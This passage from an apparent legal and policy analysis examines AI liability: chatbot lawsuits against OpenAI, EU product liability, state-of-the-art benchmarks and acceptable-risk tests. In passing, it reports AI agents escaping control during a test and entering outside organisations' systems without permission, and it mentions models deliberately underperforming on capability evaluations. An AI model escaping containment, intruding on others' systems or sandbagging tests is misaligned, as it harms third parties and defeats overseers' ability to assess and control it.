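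One phone call takes little effort, but a court would have to consider a rule for all similar accounts. If one in every 1,000 flagged users were to attack someone, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who would not have attacked anyone, and expose their private conversations. OpenAI said after the shooting that the account had not met its threshold for a report, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It then loosened the threshold and said it would have reported the account under the new one. The employees' alleged assessment comes close to the wording of the original threshold, so a jury might find that OpenAI failed to meet even its own standard.

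OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University cases, which concern a mass shooting in April 2025, gives an idea of how it may respond. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

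American law usually doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California made an exception for psychotherapists in 1976, when its Supreme Court held that they must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. No such exception clearly covers chatbots. But the Tumbler Ridge families allege that an AI company's staff read and discussed a user's plans. If they did, the company can't easily claim that it didn't know about them.

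### The states' suits and the agent incidents

The nine states suing OpenAI mainly accuse it of deceiving consumers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says the company advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers when it was neither, and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The eight suits filed on 14 October make similar claims, often in identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the shortcomings those states allege, including easily bypassed guardrails, too little testing, and a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

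Deception claims test reasonable care only indirectly, because the court asks whether the company's statements misled people. A company can exaggerate the safety of a product it built carefully, or take little care and avoid deception by promising nothing. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In a negligence case, being ahead of competitors would help OpenAI but would not decide the case, since under *The T.J. Hooper* a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

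Several of the suits also cite incidents in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission. After OpenAI lost control of an agent during a test in July 2026, fifteen states complained that the company had run the model "without reasonable controls or oversight", in the words of the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They objected that OpenAI had run the test without its filters for dangerous cyber activity and had not confirmed that the test environment was sealed, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. OpenAI evidently had the filters, but a test of how well a model can hack may be useless with them on, so the states' objection about the failure to confirm the seal is stronger.

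Iowa's October suit includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests agents. Florida cited the incidents in September when it asked for an emergency order (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and bar minors from ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Some of the eight later suits seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*).

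Four nonprofits want a court to freeze development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists. On that view, stopping is the only adequate precaution. No defendant had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

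The complaint quotes the companies' executives on the danger, including Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. His estimate helps show that the harm was foreseeable. But the Hand formula uses the risk that a precaution by the defendant would remove, and the 25 percent includes the risk from what everyone does with AI.

The agents entered the systems of other organisations, not those of the states and nonprofits. Those other organisations would find a negligence claim difficult if they lost only money and staff time.

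### What juries have decided about social media

The closest evidence from juries comes from trials about the design of social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. She said features such as endless feeds and autoplay had harmed her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

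A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* reports that the approach states now use against OpenAI has won $942 million from Meta. In August Meta also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A settlement contains no finding about how much care the company took, and companies sometimes settle claims they might have won.

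The Los Angeles verdict shows that jurors will treat a design choice as a failure of care even when the injury is psychological and has several possible causes. But it gives designers little guidance, because jurors answer questions such as "was the company negligent?" without explaining which feature was unreasonable or what change would have been enough. For example, Meta could not tell from the verdict whether a one-hour limit on scrolling would have satisfied the jurors.

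Chatbot makers may be in a weaker position than Meta was. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff had to focus on design. A chatbot writes its own messages, which makes that protection harder to claim. But the free speech argument that Judge Conway left open could help chatbot makers more if a higher court accepts it.

### Broken statutes and company policies as evidence

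A plaintiff can sometimes show that the defendant broke a statute instead of arguing about what a sensible company would have done. Lawyers call this negligence per se. California presumes negligence if the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. Judge Conway let Garcia proceed with a claim of this type under a Florida law against the sexual solicitation of minors online.

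Plaintiffs benefit most from citing a statutory violation when the statute is specific. Since January 2026, for example, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. A missing reminder is easy to prove, although the plaintiff must still show that it caused the injury. A statute that requires "reasonable efforts" saves the plaintiff almost no work, because proving a violation means proving that the efforts were unreasonable.

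States can use a statute to support a claim without suing under it. In its complaint against OpenAI, Florida disclaims any federal claim but cites federal laws "to underscore public policy and standards" that support its state claims. A judge could then find OpenAI's conduct unfair partly because a federal law prohibits it.

A company's own policy is weaker evidence than a statute. California courts let juries consider a defendant's safety rules when deciding what care was reasonable, but the rules don't set the legal standard. Virginia courts generally exclude such rules, partly because admitting them would leave companies that aim higher than the law requires worse off than companies with no rules.

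Publishing a strict policy raises a company's legal exposure if it doesn't follow the policy. Suppose two chatbot companies each take a day to review messages about suicide, but only one has published a promise to review them within an hour. Both took the same care, but the promise gives a plaintiff proof that the company considered an hour achievable. That company may also face a claim for deception.

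If the first company keeps its promise, it can show the jury a sensible rule and records of compliance. Plaintiffs can also use its example against the second company, so having no policy is risky too. The greater danger is that lawyers will advise companies to publish vague promises that nobody can prove they broke.

Weakening a safety policy also carries legal risk. The Raines' amended complaint alleges that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm and later told them to stay in the conversation. OpenAI can argue that the newer rule serves distressed users better, but the old rule still shows that refusal was technically possible.

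A large developer that departs from its published safety framework violates California's SB 53. An injured person might argue that this violation is negligence per se, but courts have not yet tested that argument.

### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but need not prove that its maker was careless. The company's effort can still matter indirectly, because many US courts judge a design by comparing its risks with its benefits and with safer alternatives. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This burden could decide a case in which nobody can measure the probabilities well, because the company would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

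A Florida jury applied strict liability to a driver-assistance system in August 2025. A Tesla running on Autopilot had hit a parked car and killed a woman while its driver was reaching for his phone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using the system on roads it was not designed for. The driver admitted that he was at fault, but the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla, which owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

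The European Union is about to apply strict liability to software throughout its market. Member states must put its revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not one would be much harder to make in Europe. It covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, but not merely because a better product exists.

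Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they often know little about how an AI system works. It gives them two kinds of help:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- **Presumptions.** The court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

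If a chatbot released in 2027 harmed a child in Germany, the family might use chat logs to make their case plausible and then obtain the company's test results. If the company withheld the results, the court would presume a defect. The company could still argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product under the preamble to the EU Product Liability Directive. Character.AI's maker relied on free speech in a similar way.

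Postponing Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act weakens one of the presumptions of defect. A hiring or medical system that breached those articles would probably have broken a mandatory safety rule. Until they apply, claimants must rely on other safety laws or prove the defect in another way.

A company can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance or what its competitors knew. For AI that the company keeps updating, the relevant period may continue long after release. Member states can restrict or remove this defence for some products. The defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, so it would not help a developer that knew users could bypass its safeguards but had found no way to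 stop them.

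## State of the art: measuring a company against the best available practice

The EU's product liability defence measures a company against the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere. Safety laws more often use the "state of the art", roughly the most advanced practice that is available and shown to work at a given time. With this benchmark, a regulator can check whether a company used the best methods without estimating the probabilities that the Hand formula needs. But laws differ on how soon a company must adopt a new method, and on how widely accepted the method must be first.

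### Three levels in German law

The best-known ranking of these benchmarks comes from the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972 German authorities granted a first construction permit for an experimental nuclear reactor at Kalkar, and a farmer who lived within a mile of it sued. The law allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing science and technology. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The Constitutional Court upheld the law and described three benchmarks that a legislature can choose from.

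When a law refers to generally accepted practice, authorities only have to find out what most practitioners think, but majority opinion lags behind new technology. A law can instead refer to the state of the art, which can include a method that most practitioners haven't yet accepted. This keeps the duty more current but makes it harder for authorities and courts to establish the facts.

The nuclear law went further and referred to the latest science and technology. According to the full German judgment, if the science shows that a precaution is needed but engineers can't yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, understates this level by describing it as what is "technically feasible at the present time".

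The court accepted the vague wording because it thought fixed rules would make reactors less safe. A precise rule would have held operators to the technology of the year parliament wrote it, while a reference to current science becomes stricter as science advances. The court admitted that this leaves some legal uncertainty, and that agencies and courts must decide what the legislature left open.

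KAN also reports a more practical test from an EU guide to the machinery rules. A solution is state of the art if it uses the most effective technical means, is generally available on the market, and has a reasonable cost given the price of the type of machine and the seriousness of the harm. Manufacturers don't have to use solutions still in development. Because the cost is judged against the price of the type of machine, not the manufacturer's budget, a manufacturer can't justify a weaker guard by having less money.

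### The AI Act's "generally acknowledged state of the art"

High-risk systems must meet the AI Act's requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", a phrase that appears in the European Commission's *Article 8* and in the marking duty. The Digital Omnibus kept the phrase, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* shows. The Act doesn't define the phrase, which combines the general acceptance required at the lowest German level with the name of the middle level, "state of the art".

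The European Commission defined "state of the art" when it requested technical standards to support the Act. Under its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the state of the art rests on consolidated findings and is "accepted as good practice in technology". The state of the art does not necessarily include research that is still experimental.

This places the Act's benchmark between generally accepted practice and the German state of the art, probably closer to generally accepted practice. If one company has shown that a new test works but nobody else uses it, the test is hardly "generally acknowledged". A court could still read the phrase more strictly, because the Commission wrote its definition for the standards bodies.

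### The stricter benchmark for general-purpose models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A company that only matches its competitors' accepted methods therefore falls short of the state of the art.

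The code's main principle is that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". A developer may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The word "conclusively" makes this exception narrow, so a less advanced test showing that a model is probably harmless is not enough.

The code is stricter about how developers assess risk than about how they reduce it. They must use at least state-of-the-art methods to test a model, to work out how it could cause harm and to estimate the risk. Safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which under the code's glossary can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Developers must keep a record of why they chose a method, and the AI Office can ask to see it.

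*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that developers can show compliance in other ways. A developer that doesn't use the code must still meet Article 55 of the Act, which requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art.

### Reusing last year's test

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is much more capable than its predecessor. Last year it gave the old model 200 written questions about handling dangerous viruses. The old model got 45 percent right, while specialists averaged 60 percent, and the developer concluded that the model would give little help to an attacker. The new model gets 97 percent of the same questions right.

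The questions no longer measure the risk, because they can't show whether the new model is slightly or far better than a specialist, or whether it could guide someone through laboratory work. The developer can't conclusively rule out the risk with this test, so the code requires a better one.

A low score would be more useful, but only if the developer made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities. Suppose the new model fails another of last year's tests, which gives it 30 minutes to break into a simulated company network. Real attackers might let it run for days with better tools. Samwald and colleagues require developers to match likely attackers' skill at getting the most out of a model, and to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

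An old test can still rule out a risk if the developer updates the way it runs the test. A model that can't break into an easy network is unlikely to break into a hard one, so the old test may be enough if the new model still fails after several days with good tools and the developer has good evidence that the model was trying.

The code also lets developers do less testing on a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A much more capable model will not qualify, and its developer must normally bring in independent evaluators too. Under the code, 20 working days is adequate for most evaluations.

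The other benchmarks would give different results. Suppose most developers still consider the virus questions adequate, two have switched to a harder test that works well, and a university has just published an experimental method. The table applies each benchmark to this case, even though Article 8 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, not models as such.

| Benchmark | What the developer would have to use |
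|---|---|
| Generally accepted practice | Last year's questions |
| AI Act, "generally acknowledged state of the art" | Probably last year's questions, until the harder test becomes accepted good practice |
| State of the art in German law | The harder test |
| State of the art in the EU code | At least the harder test, and possibly the experimental method |
| Latest science and technology | The harder test, plus any precaution that the latest research shows to be necessary; if that precaution is impossible, no release |

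### Where regulators find the benchmark

Regulators can start by comparing the safety frameworks that developers publish. They can check which dangerous capabilities each developer tests for, who does the testing, and which safeguards follow from a bad result. The frameworks contain some measurable thresholds, but each developer picks its own.

The AI Office can see more of a company's safety framework than other developers can. Companies that sign the code must give the Office their full frameworks within five working days of approving them, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risk. A developer could therefore fall behind a competitor's method that it has never seen. Punishing the developer for that would be unfair. A test like the one for machinery avoids the problem because it counts only solutions that are generally available.

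The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", a company selects metrics for its most significant risks and documents the risks it can't measure. A 2024 supplement suggests more than 200 actions for generative AI. But the framework expressly does not prescribe how much risk a company may tolerate, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different error rates.

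ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system for AI. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Outside auditors can certify the company, which they can't do under NIST's framework. The certificate shows that the company has a working process, not that its products reach any level of safety. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

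The EU therefore ordered its own standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. The Commission made its first request in May 2023. After the two bodies reported significant delays, it set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which they also missed. To save time, they agreed in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the first consultation went well, and to deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Even a valid objection may have to wait for that version.

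The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The risk management standard, which matters more for Article 9, was still a draft open for comment in May.

That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act doesn't specify them either, so providers have to choose their own. The draft covers how to set the criteria, find hazards, plan tests, choose controls and judge the remaining risk.

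More specific standards could still contain figures. The Commission's request allows for accuracy levels for certain kinds of system where justified. Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards set out the process and the evidence, and that separate profiles for each sector set the thresholds. That seems sensible, since an error rate that is tolerable in a tool that sorts invoices could be fatal in one that reads cancer scans. Each sector would still have to agree on its figures, and the general standards are already more than a year late.

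### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard gives companies more protection than a code of practice because, as the European Commission explains, it moves the burden of proof to the authorities. If a high-risk system meets the standard, authorities must presume that it complies with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

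Suppose a CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects 8 percent of qualified applicants. Its provider has followed a future, officially listed version of the risk management standard and recorded why it considers 8 percent acceptable. The presumption would then protect a figure the provider chose itself, so an authority that disagrees couldn't simply ask the provider to prove that the risk is low enough. It would have to show that the provider misapplied the standard or that the tool breaches the Act anyway.

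EN 18286 has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, following a Commission decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work, so following it creates no presumption that a product's remaining risk is acceptable. Providers also have little immediate use for it, because most duties for high-risk AI systems start in December 2027 or later.

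Technical standards can become outdated. The EU's guide to its product rules indicates that a harmonised standard should lose its presumption of conformity if it no longer reflects the generally acknowledged state of the art. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1998 that technical standards may lag behind accepted practice. A company that keeps following an old standard after its competitors have moved on could therefore lose a negligence case.

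### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

Some US states have tried to offer similar protection through safe harbours, which shield a company from liability if it has followed a named standard or procedure. Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that had broken the law could defend itself if it found and fixed the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

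Colorado's defence never took effect. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of reasonable care and the defence that went with it.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly bans developing or deploying AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Under its safe harbour, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback or adversarial testing. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's supplement for generative AI or another recognised framework.

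Following NIST's guidance is not a complete defence in Texas, because the company must also find the problem itself. It is also hard to say when a company "substantially complies" with guidance that suggests hundreds of actions and sets no thresholds. The defence applies to the state's claims under this law, so an injured user could still sue for negligence. Since the law mostly punishes intentional conduct, a company that was merely careless will rarely need the defence.

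### Small firms and weak leaders

One objection to the benchmark is that the richest companies will raise it higher than other companies can meet. A laboratory with a thousand safety researchers can develop tests that a company with ten employees could never run. If those tests become the state of the art, the small company may have to leave the market even if its product is fairly safe.

The EU code lets small companies file less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with evaluations, and it encourages all developers to share testing methods and equipment. But it doesn't exempt small companies from state-of-the-art evaluations. They can use the lighter regime for similarly safe models only if they know enough about the model they compare theirs with, which is difficult if a competitor built it.

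Few small companies will need these allowances. A common AI chip can realistically perform 400 trillion operations per second, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, before salaries and failed attempts. A company that can afford this can usually pay for serious testing as well.

The objection is stronger for high-risk systems, where no computing threshold exempts small companies. A ten-person firm that sells CV-sorting software will have to meet Articles 9 and 15, just as a larger firm will. The lower benchmark in Article 8 helps, because following accepted good practice usually costs less than matching the forefront of research. The Commission also told the standards bodies to consider small companies' costs. Further leniency would be hard to justify to job applicants, because faulty software harms them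 just as much when a small firm makes it.

The opposite objection is that the benchmark will be too low if every leading company does too little. Developers in a race might all cut testing from three months to one week, and one week would then look normal. They could also keep the benchmark low by not publishing better methods, or by sending their own experts to write the standards.

This is a serious problem for a benchmark based on general acceptance. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a US court can find a whole industry careless, but a European authority that applies "generally acknowledged" practice has less room to do so and must rely on those who write the standards. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, calls for a balanced representation of interests in standard-setting, including consumer groups, and KAN argues that committees must not settle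 for the lowest common denominator. The Commission can also refuse to list a weak standard, but the standards are more than a year overdue, so it will be under pressure to accept what it gets.

The EU code handles the problem better because it measures companies against the forefront of research as well as industry practice. A single careful developer can raise the benchmark, and so can a university or government institute that publishes a better test, even if every developer would prefer the old one.

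Even so, the best available method may not be good enough. If nobody knows how to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, a developer can use the most advanced safeguards and still release something dangerous. Under German nuclear law, regulators refused a licence when the best available safeguards were not enough. The EU code does not involve licences, but developers that sign it agree not to proceed unless the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria they have written in advance.

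## Acceptable risk: how much may remain after the precautions

Some safety rules require the risk that remains after precautions to be acceptable, however advanced the precautions are. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, and the EU's code of practice does for the most capable general-purpose models, but neither gives a figure for acceptable risk. The same problem has arisen in British workplace safety law since at least 1949, and regulators there have answered parts of it with numbers.

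### The steps of Article 9

Some hospitals use software to sort emergency patients into urgent and non-urgent cases. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so once Article 9 applies, the software's provider will have to follow the article's steps for as long as the software is in use.

The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The tool might send someone with a heart attack to the waiting room, or make more mistakes with patients who speak the local language badly. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis of the draft Act, Schuett (2022) proposes that a risk should count as "known" if the provider could have discovered it with reasonable effort, for example in a public database of AI incidents. He would also require providers to search harder for risks that could have worse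 consequences.

Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimates have to include foreseeable misuse, such as nurses accepting the tool's rating without looking at the patient. If the tool rates 1 in 200 urgent patients as non-urgent, and 1 in 50 of those patients dies because of the delay, its errors kill 1 in 10,000 urgent patients. Both figures are partly guesses before launch, so the provider must revisit them as data comes in from hospitals.

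The provider then reduces the risks in a set order, starting with design. The official text from the European Commission requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". For example, the provider could train the tool on more cases of unusual heart attacks. Where a risk remains, it may have to add controls, such as a nurse's check on every low-confidence rating. It must also give hospitals information and, where appropriate, training. It can't use a warning in the manual to replace a feasible design fix. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider doesn't have to solve a hospital's shortage of nurses, but it must design the tool with the likely working conditions in mind.

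The last step is to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The overall judgment prevents a provider from splitting a large risk into small ones. Twenty hazards that each kill 1 patient in 100,000 look minor individually, but together they kill about 1 in 5,000. If the risk is still too high, the provider must repeat the process. Article 9 doesn't specify what happens when no further measure works. Schuett infers that the provider must then stop developing or selling the system.

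### Test thresholds and "appropriate" accuracy

The provider must set its test thresholds before it tests the tool, so it can't choose them to fit the results. But the only guidance on where to set them is that they must be "appropriate to the intended purpose".

The triage provider might require 95 percent confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent patients. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n urgent patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this falls to 5 percent when n is about 3,000, so the provider would need to test the tool on about 3,000 urgent patients without a miss. One miss would raise the number to about 4,700. A provider that finds this too expensive could choose a threshold of 1 in 100 instead, which would take only about 300 urgent patients without a miss. Article 9 doesn't settle whether the looser threshold would be appropriate.

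Whether the tool meets Article 15's duty of "appropriate" accuracy also depends on how the provider measures accuracy. If 500 of 10,000 patients need help quickly, a tool that misses 250 of them and raises 50 false alarms is right about 97 percent of all patients but misses half of the urgent cases. The provider could truthfully print "97 percent accurate" in the instructions. Schuett thinks benchmarks can help a provider interpret "appropriate", but he also describes setting such thresholds as an open problem, especially for questions like "how fair is fair enough?"

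The draft European standard on risk management, from CEN-CENELEC, leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider but makes the procedure more concrete. It has separate processes for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Germany's public consultation on the draft closed only on 11 November 2026.

### Whether cost and benefit count

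The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable because a provider can always add one more measure.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino based their criticism on the history of medical device regulation, where EU law used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh cost against safety. The European edition then required manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". Certification bodies reported that they no longer knew where a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised companies to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that the strict wording had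 encouraged companies to hide the trade-off, and that in practice manufacturers met the duty by pointing to the state of the art.

They preferred the European Parliament's version, which required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They said a reasonable judgment considers how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs, and how much it reduces the product's usefulness. The first three also appear in the Hand formula. The last explains why countries don't set a speed limit of 5 km/h. Weighing usefulness can also count against a product, because the residual risk of a system that does little good may be unacceptable even after the provider has done everything feasible.

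The final Act combines elements of both positions. It drops "as far as possible" and limits the search for risks to reasonably foreseeable ones, but it also omits "reasonably" from the test for residual risk, which must be "judged to be acceptable". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets this as requiring providers to keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits, much like the British test.

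The text supports that reading somewhat, since it calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. But Article 9 never mentions cost, while the marking duty in Article 50(2) does, so the drafters could have included it in Article 9 too. The most natural reading may be that cost can excuse a provider from adding a particular measure but can't make a dangerous system acceptable. If the only fix for the triage tool costs more than the company earns, the company may have to give up the tool.

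It is hard to judge whether a risk is acceptable without considering benefits. If nurses working alone miss 1 in 100 urgent patients and the tool misses 1 in 200, banning the tool would lead to more deaths. Medical device law expressly requires weighing risks against benefits, but Article 9 doesn't. A provider will surely make the comparison anyway, and an authority would find it hard to ignore.

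### Whose values count

Suppose the same tool halves the misses overall but doubles them for patients who speak the local language badly, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. A hospital manager and the affected patients could agree on every figure, yet the manager might accept that trade while the patients might not.

Schuett defines acceptable risk using an international guide for safety standards, which describes it as the level accepted "based on the current values of society". For the AI Act, he takes this to mean a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. He adds that providers may want to consider their own risk appetite, meaning how much risk they are willing to take. For the triage tool, the company's risk appetite could conflict with that level of protection, because the company earns the revenue while patients bear the risk.

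Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that engineers at the provider have the standing to make such a choice for society, and note that companies gain by choosing the less costly option when in doubt. They don't trust standards bodies to make it either, since these consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. They cite Google, which decided in 2023 to "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept to keep up with OpenAI. If industry practice defines acceptable risk, one company's commercial decision can change the acceptable level for everyone.

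They want regulators to give guidance, affected groups to have a say, and providers to resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. Parliament's version of Article 9 would have involved experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", but the final text doesn't mention them. Consultation would at least reveal that the triage tool shifts risk onto one group. It wouldn't produce a number that everyone accepts, and Teichmann points out that the Act has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

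### The British test of gross disproportion

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading interpretation comes from a case about a death in a coal mine. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a section of underground roadway collapsed on a Mr Edwards as he walked along it, and the National Coal Board argued that shoring it up would have cost too much. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

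In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found for his widow. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must therefore take a precaution even when its burden somewhat exceeds its benefit, which the Hand formula would not require.

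The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the same phrase and also makes the employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), relies on Edwards to interpret the phrase. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, objects that Edwards was an injury claim from before the 1974 Act, not a criminal case.

How much disproportion is "gross" depends on the risk. HSE has no formula for it and decides case by case, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Costs could be up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry draft that summarises HSE's view, expresses the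 test as a ratio. A company may leave out a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

For example, a warehouse might consider extra sensors that stop its AI-controlled robots from hitting workers. The sensors cost £0.5 million a year and prevent injuries worth £0.2 million a year, a ratio of 2.5. A plain cost-benefit test would not require them, because they cost more than they save. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must spend up to £0.6 million a year, so it has to buy the sensors. With a factor of 2, the limit would be £0.4 million a year, and it could refuse.

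The company must also subtract from the cost any money that the measure saves it. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for sites with major hazards, gives lower plant replacement costs as an example. If the sensors save £150,000 a year in damaged robots, the net cost is £350,000 and the ratio falls to 1.75, so the company must buy them even with a factor of 2. In the nuclear industry, at least, the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), ignores a company's ability to pay.

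Applying the factor still requires an estimate of the benefit. If the experts in the warehouse case can say only that the sensors prevent between £0.1 million and £0.4 million of harm a year, the ratio of cost to benefit is between 1.25 and 5. With a factor of 3, the outcome depends on whether the true figure is above about £0.17 million. The test makes the company bear more of the uncertainty, which is why Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested it as a compromise for the AI Act. They thought it suited AI because some AI risks are very unlikely but very grave.

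### Britain's tolerability figures

HSE also has figures for the risk itself. It first developed them for nuclear power and extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They divide an individual's risk of death into three regions.

| Region | Worker's risk of death per year | Risk per year for a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in extraordinary cases | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
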